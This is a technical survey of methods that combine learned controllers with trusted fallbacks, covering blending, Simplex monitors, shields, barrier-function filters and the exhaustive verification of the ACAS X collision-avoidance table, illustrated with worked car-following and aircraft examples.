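The experimenters trained the learned controller with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, on data from May to August 2019, when drivers' arrivals to charge their cars were concentrated in a daily peak. Arrivals spread out as more people worked from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the training data no longer represented the conditions in which the controller was used.

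| Test period | Learned controller alone | Adaptive blend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The blend lost some reward under familiar conditions but gained more after the shift. The published results do not include the LQR alone, which might have scored even higher than the blend in 2021. In that case, the learned part lowered the blend's reward. The rewards are also hard to compare across periods because the number of cars changed. The learned controller's reward was only 4% lower in 2021 than in late 2019, so the damage from the biased data is visible only in comparison with the blend.

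### Consistency and robustness

Learning-augmented algorithms combine untrusted predictions with a method that works without them. Researchers measure this compromise by the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is perfect, and robustness is the worst ratio over all predictions.

For example, a controller with a consistency of 1.1 and a robustness of 2 has a cost at most 10% above the lowest possible when the advice is perfect, and at most twice the lowest possible when the advice is terrible. If the trusted controller alone guarantees a cost within 1.5 times the lowest possible, the designer has accepted a weaker worst-case guarantee, 2 instead of 1.5, in return for better results when the advice is good. Robustness in this sense limits only the cost, so it accounts for collisions only to the extent that the cost function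 penalizes them.

These two ratios don't measure how an algorithm performs when the advice is slightly wrong. According to *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), even an algorithm with the best possible pair of ratios can perform badly in that case. Its example is one-way trading, the problem of deciding when to exchange one currency for another as the rate varies. A trader who waits for a predicted peak of 100 gets the best rate if the prediction is right, but if the rate peaks at 99, the trader may have to accept a much lower rate at the end.

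### Using Q-values to set the weight

A learned controller that outputs only its chosen action doesn't provide an estimate of that action's cost. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) asks whether Q-values, which contain this information, allow a better combination of consistency and robustness. Its algorithm, PROP (for "projection pursuit"), uses costs instead of rewards, so a lower Q-value is better.

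At each step, PROP obtains an action from each controller and measures the distance between them. It then sets a radius around the trusted action and executes the action within that radius closest to the learned one. The executed action lies on the line between the two controllers' actions, so PROP is a form of blending. If the two actions are 4 apart and the radius is 3, the weight on the learned action is 0.75.

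Without Q-values, PROP uses a fixed weight λ. Its consistency is 1 + O((1 − λ)γ) and its robustness is ROB + O(λγ), where ROB is the ratio the trusted controller guarantees by itself and O(·) omits constant factors. Here γ is the size of the action space, not the discount factor. For a car that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 6, γ would be 6. A higher λ improves consistency but worsens robustness, and Li and colleagues prove that no fixed λ avoids this trade-off.

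The robustness guarantee for a fixed weight is consistent with the earlier instability result because here the actions are bounded. In the matrix example, the gap between the two commands grows with the deviations. If the executed command could instead push each deviation at most 1 away from where the trusted command would have put it, the trusted controller would eventually keep x within 2 and y within 18.

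With Q-values, PROP can adjust the weight as it runs. After each step it calculates the temporal-difference error, which measures how much worse things turned out than the Q-values predicted:

δ = cost of the step + lowest Q-value in the new state − Q-value of the action taken

If an action had a Q-value of 10, the step cost 1 and the lowest Q-value in the new state is 9, then δ is 0. If the lowest Q-value is 12 instead, δ is 3. PROP adds up these errors and shrinks the radius as the total rises:

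radius = distance between the two actions − (β / L) × total of δ

L limits how fast the Q-values change with the action, and the designer chooses β. The radius cannot fall below zero. If β / L = 0.5 and the actions are 4 apart, a total of 3 gives a radius of 2.5 and a weight of 0.625 on the learned controller's action. At a total of 8 or more, the radius is zero and the trusted controller has full control.

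Li and colleagues conclude that this version has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of ROB plus a term that vanishes as the run gets longer, so it eventually does about as well as the better of the two controllers. Exact Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation, so the errors are zero on average and PROP follows the learned actions. If the Q-values are wrong, either the total loss stays below some constant, or the errors accumulate and PROP switches to the trusted controller. A constant loss matters less in a longer run. If the best possible cost is 1 per step, an extra cost of 50 adds 0.5 to the ratio over 100 steps but only 0.005 over 10,000.

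This argument needs stronger conditions than the theorem states. The proof assumes that the error in the Q-values stays below a constant, however long the run. But Q-values here are total remaining costs, so their errors can grow with the length of the run. Suppose the learned controller always chooses an action that costs 2 per step when another costs 1, and the trusted controller costs 1.2 per step. If the learned Q-values correctly predict 2 per step for the chosen action and wrongly give the alternative a higher cost, δ is always zero. PROP then follows the learned controller forever, at twice the lowest possible cost. Temporal-difference errors only reveal wrong predictions about the actions taken, so they can't show that an action the controller never tries would be better.

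Randomness also undermines the consistency result. Even with exact Q-values, random outcomes make δ positive on some steps and negative on others. The sum of 100 independent errors of +1 or −1 is typically about 10 away from zero. A positive total moves PROP away from perfect advice, while a negative total brings no offsetting gain because PROP was already following the advice fully. The proof cancels positive totals against negative ones, which is valid only if every error is zero, as in a system without randomness.

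The comparison with fixed weights also does not isolate the benefit of Q-values. The impossibility proof covers only PROP with a fixed λ, and a method given only actions could still vary its weight, as the decreasing-weight method does.

Other assumptions are that small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in cost, and that the Q-values vary smoothly with the action. The effects of a disturbance must also die out under the trusted controller, so that their total over time is limited. A controller that halves the error at every step meets this condition, because an initial error of one metre adds up to only two metres over time. The condition fails if a disturbance can cause a collision, since no controller can return a wrecked car to the state it would otherwise have reached.

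In the main experiment, a simulated robot chose its acceleration to follow an unknown rose-shaped path, with an LQR as the trusted controller. PROP is the learned controller alone when β = 0 and the LQR alone when β is infinite, so the experiment compared both controllers with blends of the two. Values of β between 5 and 25 gave the highest average reward. But the learned controller alone never converged during training, so the result does not show how close PROP comes to a learned controller that works well.

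In a further test, the average disturbance changed from 0.5 to −0.5 after 700 of 1,000 training episodes. PROP's reward recovered quickly with β = 10 when each action component could range from −100 to 100, and with β = 1 when the range was −5 to 5. A designer may therefore have to retune β for each system.

### Weights that can recover, and other ways to combine

If the weight on the learned controller can only fall, the controller can't regain influence after a temporary problem. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, lets the weight rise again and applies it to forecasts instead of actions. In car following, for example, one forecast could be a learned prediction of the lead car's speed, and the other could assume that this speed stays constant. The controller takes a weighted average of the two forecasts and uses model predictive control to make a single plan from it.

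The weight changes after a delay, because the controller can't score a forecast for the next 50 steps until those steps have passed. It then moves the weight in the direction that would have reduced the forecast error. Li repeats that a fixed weight may fail to stabilise the system, and proves a bound on the competitive ratio for the adaptive version. Its main error term is

ab / (a + b)

where a is the total squared error of the learned forecasts and b that of the default ones, with both giving more weight to the near future. If b = 100, the term is 0.99 for a = 1 and only 99 for a = 10,000, so terrible learned forecasts do little more harm than the default ones. The formula treats the two errors as unrelated. If both forecasts err in the same direction, averaging cannot cancel the errors and the term can be up to twice as large, but the smaller error still limits the damage.

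The method also keeps the system within its constraints, but this relies on the strong assumption that any action that satisfies the constraints for one possible value of the unknown quantities satisfies them for all possible values. The assumption would fail if road grip were one of the unknowns. In the earlier car-following example, holding speed for two seconds from a gap of 55 metres shortens the gap to 45 metres, which is enough on a dry road but not on a wet one.

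Another way to combine two controllers is to choose one controller's action at each step instead of averaging them. *Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) does this with two learned value functions, one for a controller trained only for reward and one for a controller that provably reaches a goal. It compares how much each value has improved over its previous best. If the reward-trained controller's value has improved more, that controller acts with a probability that shrinks over time. Eventually only the goal-reaching controller acts, so the combination inherits its guarantee. As with the decreasing weight, this requires abandoning the other controller, however well it performs.

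In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the combined controller had an average return of 1,719, compared with 1,684 and 1,632 for its two component controllers. The gain of 35 over the better component is small compared with the combined controller's standard deviation of 54, while each component's standard deviation was about 7. At the settings used, the reward-trained controller can act on an average of at most 80 of the 1,000 steps in each episode. The test used an ordinary reinforcement learning controller, with no proven guarantee, as the goal-reaching controller.

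Designers can also restrict learning to controllers that are all stable. *React to Surprises* (2025) does this with a family of neural-network controllers called Youla-REN. The name refers to the Youla parametrisation, which describes every stabilising controller for a linear system by a stable filter applied to a model's prediction errors. Averaging two stable filters gives another stable filter, so averaging controllers in this form preserves stability even when averaging their feedback matrices would not. Training can then adjust the network without losing stability, whatever the reward or data. But a stable controller can still perform poorly, for example if it was trained on unrepresentative data.

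## Rules that block the learned action or take over

Unlike blends, action filters and fallback controllers leave the learned action unchanged until they intervene. They intervene based on a calculation of whether the machine could still recover after that action, and this calculation can be wrong.

### A braking rule that permits a crash

Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second, and the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The following car can brake at 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2, and it picks a new action every half second. The learned controller selects acceleration. During the next half second, the gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres and the closing speed rises to 11 metres per second. If the car then brakes, the gap shrinks by another 11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 metres before the two speeds match. Accelerating is therefore safe only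 if the initial gap is more than 17.35 metres.

At 18 metres, a filter with this rule permits the acceleration. But suppose one number in its model is wrong, because the road is damp and the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared. After half a second of acceleration, the car has 12.75 metres left and needs 11² / (2 × 4) = 15.1 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the leader at about 4.4 metres per second. The crash was avoidable until the car accelerated. Braking immediately would have taken only 12.5 of the 18 metres, and even holding its speed for half a second before braking would have been safe.

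Using 4 instead of 5 in the formula raises the limit to 20.4 metres. The rule is then correct on the damp road, but on a dry road it blocks safe accelerations when the gap is between 17.35 and 20.4 metres.

### Conditions for a sound takeover

The Simplex architecture applies the same test to a whole controller. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the learned action would lead to and checks whether the fallback controller could recover from there. If it could, the system executes the learned action; otherwise, the fallback takes over from the current state, which the previous check showed to be recoverable. Repeating this argument at every step proves that the system never leaves the fallback's safe region, however bad the learned controller is. The proof requires a model of the machine but not of the learned controller.

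*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions formally. The system must start in a set of states from which the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in the set, and the monitor must never approve an unsafe action. The theorem shows that if both conditions hold in the circumstances where the system is used, every executed action satisfies the safety constraints. However, the assumptions keep the system in the set only when the fallback acts, so the constraints must also require every action to lead to a state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For example, a rule that forbade only collisions within the next half second would let the car accelerate with 14 metres left. The car would then have 8.75 metres left and need 12.1 metres to stop.

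Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems in 2025. One balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a small neural network as the learned controller and a hand-designed linear fallback. They approximated the fallback's safe region by an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1

Here x lists the two angles and their rates of change, measured from the balanced position, and P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The expression is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback takes over at 1 and returns control only below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. To check the region, they simulated starts along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered every time. As they point out, such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

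This monitor tests the current state rather than the predicted one because computing time was short. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts, although this never happened in their experiments. In the car example, such a monitor would permit acceleration at 14 metres, because a car that brakes immediately needs only 10 metres to stop. The round trip to the neural network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds in each control period, so the monitor also switches to the fallback if no new command arrives in time.

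Their other system is a small rover that drives along a corridor, and its monitor uses distance zones instead of a safe region computed from a model. As the rover enters successive zones, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. They set the distances by experiment because the wheels slip on the floor. The rover stopped in time when driven towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. The sideways zones are smaller, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues justify the smaller zones by noting that the network's speed commands never exceed 1 metre per second. Their simulated cyber-attack broke that assumption by doubling the network's commands. The rover still finished the course, but a single run is little evidence about the worst case.

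### A proven safe region on a real robot

A safe region that has to hold in all conditions is small, so the fallback takes over often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate region for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and treats a state as safe only if it is safe for all of them. The regions are computed beforehand, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback controller on a laptop. The check on the robot takes 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

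Their wheeled robot has to stay within one metre of its path. It has two fallbacks, a slower one with a larger safe region and a faster one that recovers sooner. The monitor approves an action if either fallback could recover from the predicted state. It returns control to the learned controller only when the robot is inside a smaller region where the fallback provably shrinks any remaining error.

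The experimenters then injected faults. In the simulations that used the same model as the proof, the main controller was a copy of a fallback with its steering reversed for three seconds. They also ran tests in a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the physical robot. The table gives the largest deviation on random paths for the simulations that used the proof's model, and on any of the circular tracks for the other tests.

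| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Matched model | Realistic simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof requires only one-step prediction, which kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs with the matched model. On the physical robot, one-step prediction allowed a deviation of more than 11 metres. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier, which compensates for the physics missing from the model. But the experimenters found how far ahead to predict by testing, so the proof no longer covers the result. They suggest adding wheel slip and delays to the model instead.

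Having two fallbacks helped little. With the matched model, the faulty controller could stray an average of 0.44 metres before the takeover when both fallbacks were available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for the single fallbacks. On the physical robot with half-second prediction, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but the pair exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions, when the monitor switched to the faster fallback during a recovery.

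A neural network trained to imitate a human operator also drove the robot on an urban track, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the fallbacks intervened three times, for about a second at most, and the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. It is unclear what either part contributed, because there were no runs of the network alone or of a fallback alone on the same track.

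A correct safe region also doesn't help if the monitor gets the conditions wrong. Jäger and colleagues estimate curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. With many points, the estimate can miss a sharp bend, so the monitor approves actions it should block, while with few points, noise triggers needless takeovers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the software that describes the scene leaves out a pedestrian. All later reasoning can then be formally correct but still wrong about what is on the road.

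### Shields computed from a specification

For a system with finitely many states, a program can compute the rule. The designer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, such as "the gap is always greater than zero". The program then works backwards from the states that violate the requirement.

In this example, the gap is measured in car lengths, and each action lowers the closing speed by 1 length per step, raises it by 1 or leaves it unchanged. The gap then shrinks by the new speed. The program first marks all states with a gap of zero or less. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to marked states, and repeats this until it finds no more. With a gap of 1 and a speed of 2, even braking reduces the gap to 0, so the program marks this state. With a gap of 3 and a speed of 3, braking leads to the state just marked and the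 other two actions reduce the gap to 0 or less, so the next pass marks this state too.

The resulting filter, or shield, permits an action if and only if it leads to an unmarked state. With a gap of 6 and a speed of 2, accelerating would lead to a gap of 3 and a speed of 3, which is marked, so the shield blocks it. Holding speed would lead to a gap of 4 and a speed of 2, which is unmarked. If the leader can also brake, the shield permits only actions that lead to an unmarked state whatever the leader does.

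The requirement then holds forever from any unmarked state, whichever learned controller is used. The shield blocks only the actions it must, given the model. This method needs a finite model that lists every possible next state, though not the probabilities. Such models grow quickly, as the half-metre grid for car following did when a second car was added ahead. Coarser cells reduce the number of states, but each cell then has more possible successors, so the shield blocks more actions.

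### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the list of states by giving each state a number, B, that is zero or negative throughout the safe region. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) requires every state with B ≤ 0 to satisfy the constraints and to have an available action that leads to another state with B ≤ 0. The filter considers only actions that keep B at or below zero and picks the one closest to the learned action. If the model is exact, the constraints hold forever.

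For the car, B can be the braking distance minus the gap:

B = (closing speed)² / (2 × 5) − gap

At 18 metres and 10 metres per second, B = 10 − 18 = −8. Accelerating gives 12.1 − 12.75 = −0.65, so the filter permits it, as the braking rule did. A common stricter condition limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region:

B(next state) ≤ β × B(current state), with β between 0 and 1

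With β = 0.5, the next B must be −4 or less. Holding speed would make B −3, so the filter applies gentle braking of about 0.9 metres per second squared.

The designer first has to find B. No general method exists for nonlinear systems, and hand-made functions can be unsafe or overcautious, as He and colleagues note. The model also has to be accurate. Designers can add a margin to the predicted B to cover the difference between the model and the real system, as *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does. A margin of 1 metre would have blocked the fatal acceleration, because it raises the predicted B from −0.65 to 0.35, which is above zero.

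A margin can leave the filter with no permitted action. Suppose the closing speed is 11 and the gap is 13 metres, so B = −0.9. Full braking keeps B at −0.9 in the model, and every other action raises it. With a margin of 1 metre, no action passes, although full braking would stop the approach 0.9 metres short of a collision. The designer has to specify a fallback action for such cases, which here is full braking. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study how this problem arises when safety constraints conflict with the limits of motors or brakes, and derive tests for linear systems that certify regions where the filter always has a permitted action.

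Even a filter that always has a permitted action controls only what B measures. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) shows that a barrier filter can make other parts of a system's state grow without limit when they would have stayed bounded without it. A filter can also create new resting points, as *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) reports from earlier analyses, and these can stop the system from reaching its goal. For example, if a robot's goal lies directly behind a wall, the learned controller keeps commanding forward motion, the filter keeps cancelling it, and the robot stands still.

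### Rapid switching

Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn a filter on and off many times a second. Jäger and colleagues warn that this switching degrades performance and wears out motors. It can also make the system unstable. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) points to a machine with two flexibly connected masses and concludes that a filtered system can be unstable even if it is stable both with the filter on and with it off.

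This can happen with the two controllers from the blending example, each of which is stable on its own. If they alternate at every step, the larger deviation grows about 16.5-fold every two steps, even faster than under an equal blend. But if each controller runs for at least six steps at a time, the deviations die out. Designers therefore often set a minimum time between switches, or use two separate thresholds as Nesti and colleagues did. A minimum time should apply only to handing control back, so that it doesn't delay a takeover.

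### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan at each step instead of relying on a function computed in advance. The plan must satisfy the constraints throughout and end in a set of states that the designer knows to be safe. Among such plans, the filter looks for the one whose first action is closest to the learned action. It executes that first action and keeps the rest of the plan as a backup. If the model is exact, the backup is still valid at the next step and can be extended with a known safe action, so the filter always has a permitted action as long as a plan exists at the start.

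In the car example, the plan could be to accelerate for half a second and then brake until the gap stops shrinking. Braking from a closing speed of 11 takes 2.2 seconds, so the plan needs six half-second steps. At a closing speed of 10, a filter that can plan only four steps finds no plan that starts with accelerating or holding speed, so it brakes fully even if the leader is 200 metres away. This caution increases d in the filter bound. He and colleagues note that as the plan gets longer, the safe region approaches the largest one possible.

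Longer plans take longer to compute. Jäger and colleagues warn that, for many nonlinear systems, it is difficult to guarantee that the search for a plan will finish before the next action is due. If it doesn't, the filter can continue with the backup plan, which is safe only if the model predicted the current state correctly.

### A filter that is itself a learned value function

He and colleagues train a neural network to do the filter's work. Its output, Q(x, u), estimates the value of B after action u in state x. This resembles an ordinary Q-value, but lower is better, and it depends on the worst moment of a plan instead of the sum of rewards. To produce training data, they sample states and, for each one, use a known model to find the seven-step plan with the smallest worst-case violation. The trained filter needs no model while it runs.

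The network's errors could make the filter approve an unsafe action or block every safe one. Their theorem gives a tolerable level of error. Suppose that every learned value is within Δ of the true one, and that every safe state has an action with a true Q of −λ or less. The filter permits actions with a learned Q of at most −λ + Δ. At least one action always passes, because an action with a true Q of −λ or less has a learned Q of at most −λ + Δ. Any action that passes has a true Q of at most −λ + 2Δ. If Δ is no more than λ/2, this is zero or less, so the next state is safe and the same argument applies there.

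The braking function used for the car doesn't qualify, because at the edge of the safe region full braking only keeps B at 0. The designer can create a margin by calculating B as if the car could brake at only 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 5. Full braking then always brings B to about −0.06 metres or lower, so the theorem tolerates errors of up to 3 centimetres. If the model is also wrong, λ must be even larger. As with the Bellman error, tests on samples can miss the largest error.

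In the simulation, the filter supervised three controllers that balanced a pendulum between elastic walls: a network that imitated a planner, a controller trained with a form of reinforcement learning, and a linear controller. All 551 starting states were close to the edge of the safe region. The table shows the share of runs without a violation.

| Filter | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Linear |
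|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 37% | 57% |
| Learned Q, no allowance for error | 70% | 47% | 66% |
| Learned Q, tightened constraints only | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Learned Q, with the theorem's slack λ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These filters used a network whose output is at most quadratic in the action, which makes the best permitted action easy to find. A more flexible network with the same slack reached only 92–97%, mainly because the search for a permitted action often returned poor solutions. A planner with no learned part that looked seven steps ahead was also safe in every run, but it took 38.5 milliseconds per action, compared with about 1 millisecond for the quadratic filter. In this experiment, learning therefore saved computing time but did not improve safety over planning.

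The monitor in a Simplex system can also be a learned value function. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes one trained to decide when a simulated drone should cut its motors and open a parachute. The monitor computes a weighted sum of the drone's velocity, the wind and the distances to the edge of the permitted airspace. Without a monitor, random wind blew the drone out of that airspace in about a quarter of flights. The learned monitor gave a better balance between needless parachute openings and escapes than a rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. But that rule does not account for speed or wind, so a braking-distance rule would have been a fairer comparison. The test also covered only one planned route, and there is no proof that the learned monitor is safe.

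### Letting the safety layer use learned information

Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce over-caution by sharing information. Its one-way predecessor, Perception Simplex, protects a self-driving car when the car's neural network misses an obstacle. A simple geometric program finds obstacles in laser-scanner data and provably detects any that are tall enough for their distance. This guarantee determines a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

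Bansal and colleagues let this safety layer use the neural network's lane boundaries. It still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes. They tested this in a driving simulator by replaying the network's actions from an empty road, as if it had missed the obstacle, with ten runs per setting. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected network crashed every time, while both protected versions always stopped. When it was in the next lane, nobody crashed, and the shares of routes completed were:

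- 10% with Perception Simplex
- 70% with shared lane information
- 100% with the unprotected network

The safety layer can also send the obstacle's location to the planner and let it try again before forcing a stop. In a different simulator, with the obstacle in the car's own lane, this let the car complete 29 of 39 routes. It worked when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested sharing information in both directions in one system.

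The safety proof allows the safety layer to use a learned output only if that output and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other. Lane detection meets this condition. The car remains protected against missed obstacles as long as the lanes are correct, but if the network gets the lanes wrong and also misses an obstacle, sharing its lane output with the safety layer makes a crash more likely. Perception Simplex would brake for an obstacle in the car's lane, whereas the new version may place that obstacle in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

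Bansal and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with sharing. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, the probability of failure is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with sharing and 92% for the unprotected network.

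They exclude this double fault from the guarantees of both designs. How much that matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. In their test system, a single neural network produces both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data, so one bad input could cause both faults. Their definition of independence allows this, because it rules out a path from one function to the other but not a shared source.

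## Exhaustive checking of an aircraft collision-avoidance system against proved rules

When a controller stores its values in a table, a program can check every entry instead of a sample. Researchers have done this for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, by comparing its advice with rules they derived from the motion of aircraft and proved correct.

### A computed table with hand-set corrections

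The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing ACAS X as a successor to TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft have long had to carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tell the pilot how to change the aircraft's vertical speed. TCAS picks the instruction by fixed rules, while ACAS X picks the one with the highest score. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines the version for airliners. That version can issue 16 instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

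The scores are Q-values. The designers wrote a model of how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. They gave a large negative reward to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. They gave a small negative reward to each advisory, because needless advisories distract pilots. They then used dynamic programming, which solves Bellman's equation step by step, to compute a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of states.

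The designers computed the table from a model rather than training it, so it is not a learned value function. It can still be wrong, because the model simplifies real flight and the grid is coarse. Engineers use learning only when they train smaller neural networks to replace the table.

In flight, the system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring grid points. It then corrects the result with "online scores", which designers set by hand for factors the model leaves out, such as nearness to the ground or coordination with another ACAS X aircraft. These corrections work like the penalty on Q-values in the car-following example.

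### Deriving a rule for safe advice

Jeannin and colleagues ignored the scores at first and asked when a given advisory is safe. For an order to climb, they worked out the lowest path that a pilot who obeys could follow. Let v be the aircraft's vertical speed, v\* the speed that the advisory demands and a the smallest acceleration expected of the pilot, a quarter of gravity. If the pilot reacts at once and v is below v\*, the aircraft's height gain after t seconds is at least:

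vt + ½at² until it reaches v\*

v\*t − (v\* − v)² / (2a) afterwards

The advisory is safe if, at every future moment, the other aircraft (the intruder) is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. The advisory cannot be proved safe if the intruder is ever above the path and within 500 feet horizontally, because the pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires.

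Suppose both aircraft are flying level, 5,500 feet apart, and closing at 500 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally from the 10th to the 12th second. If the equipped aircraft is ordered to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, it rises at least 211 feet in the first ten seconds. The order is therefore safe if the intruder starts below the equipped aircraft, level with it, or less than 111 feet above it.

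A slow pilot response changes this result greatly. During the delay, the rule allows for the worst case, in which the pilot accelerates up or down at a third of gravity. With a three-second delay, the equipped aircraft could dive first and still be 76 feet below its original altitude after ten seconds. The rule then accepts the order to climb only if the intruder starts more than 176 feet below the aircraft. It therefore rejects the order when the intruder starts at the same altitude, even though a pilot who held altitude for three seconds and then climbed would clear the intruder by 136 feet.

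Jeannin and colleagues proved the rule with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems in which continuous motion and discrete decisions interact. They showed that if every advisory passes the rule when the system issues it, no near-collision ever follows, whichever permitted path the pilot takes. The rule refers to infinitely many future moments, which a computer cannot test one by one, so they derived a second version that needs only arithmetic on the current state and proved that the two are equivalent.

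### 648 billion comparisons

The table's grid has 698,819 combinations of horizontal distance, relative speed and angle. For each of these, it has 928,125 combinations of relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the previous advisory. The program checked the table's recommended advisory at all 648,591,384,375 resulting points. It counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the rule while another available advisory passed.

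| | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |
| All other points | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |

The larger share includes points at which no advisory passes, for instance because the aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre, so not all of its points are safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues later counted between 10 and 13 billion such points among the states with no earlier advisory in force, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

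The 2.3% is not a probability of bad advice either, because the count weights every point equally, however rarely aircraft reach it, and the grid is finer where the designers expected more danger. Altitude steps are 50 feet when the aircraft are at nearly the same height and grow to 4,000 feet at the edge of the table.

### An order not to climb

In one counterexample, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second.

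If nobody intervenes, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are 1,840 feet apart horizontally. When they come within 500 feet horizontally, the equipped aircraft is about 740 feet above the intruder, so they pass safely.

The table instead gives the advisory "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after about six seconds, having gained 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending towards that altitude. After 19 seconds the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and they pass each other with a vertical gap of 67 feet. The near-collision would not have happened without the advisory.

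Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and found that a major cause was a poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally. An estimate that was too early would explain the advice. If the aircraft had met after 12 seconds, they would have collided on their original paths, and levelling off would have left 445 feet between them. In response, the development team started work on the timing component.

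Jeannin and colleagues reported in 2016 that the team had also found this flaw independently, through simulation. The exhaustive check had the advantage of listing every grid point at which the rule and the table disagreed, including states that a simulation might never visit.

### False alarms and missed faults

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are not real faults. The 2015 rule assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice every second. Engineers ran many counterexamples through the full system, which often resolved them with a later advisory.

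The 2016 study therefore proved a more lenient rule, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. With a 3-second delay and the same assumed pilot, the count fell from about 15 billion to 278 million. Across all the delays and accelerations tested, it ranged from 32 million to 899 million. In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher but descending faster. The table recommends maintaining the descent. The strongest descent the system can order later, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to stay clear of the intruder. A climb ordered at the start would have worked.

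Even this rule is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so some of its counterexamples are harmless. The assumptions about pilots are also severe. In one 2015 example, the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", which the rule forbids. The vertical gap falls below the required 100 feet only if the pilot starts to climb in the second before the next advisory, and even then it is 99.84 feet.

The check can also miss real faults. It assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that the system knows every position exactly. An advisory that passes may be dangerous if the intruder turns. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. It proves conditions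 under which the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, even if the intruder manoeuvres in the worst possible way within set limits. This guarantee is weaker in one respect than the 2015 theorem, which covers every response that obeys the advisory, because it establishes only that a safe response exists.

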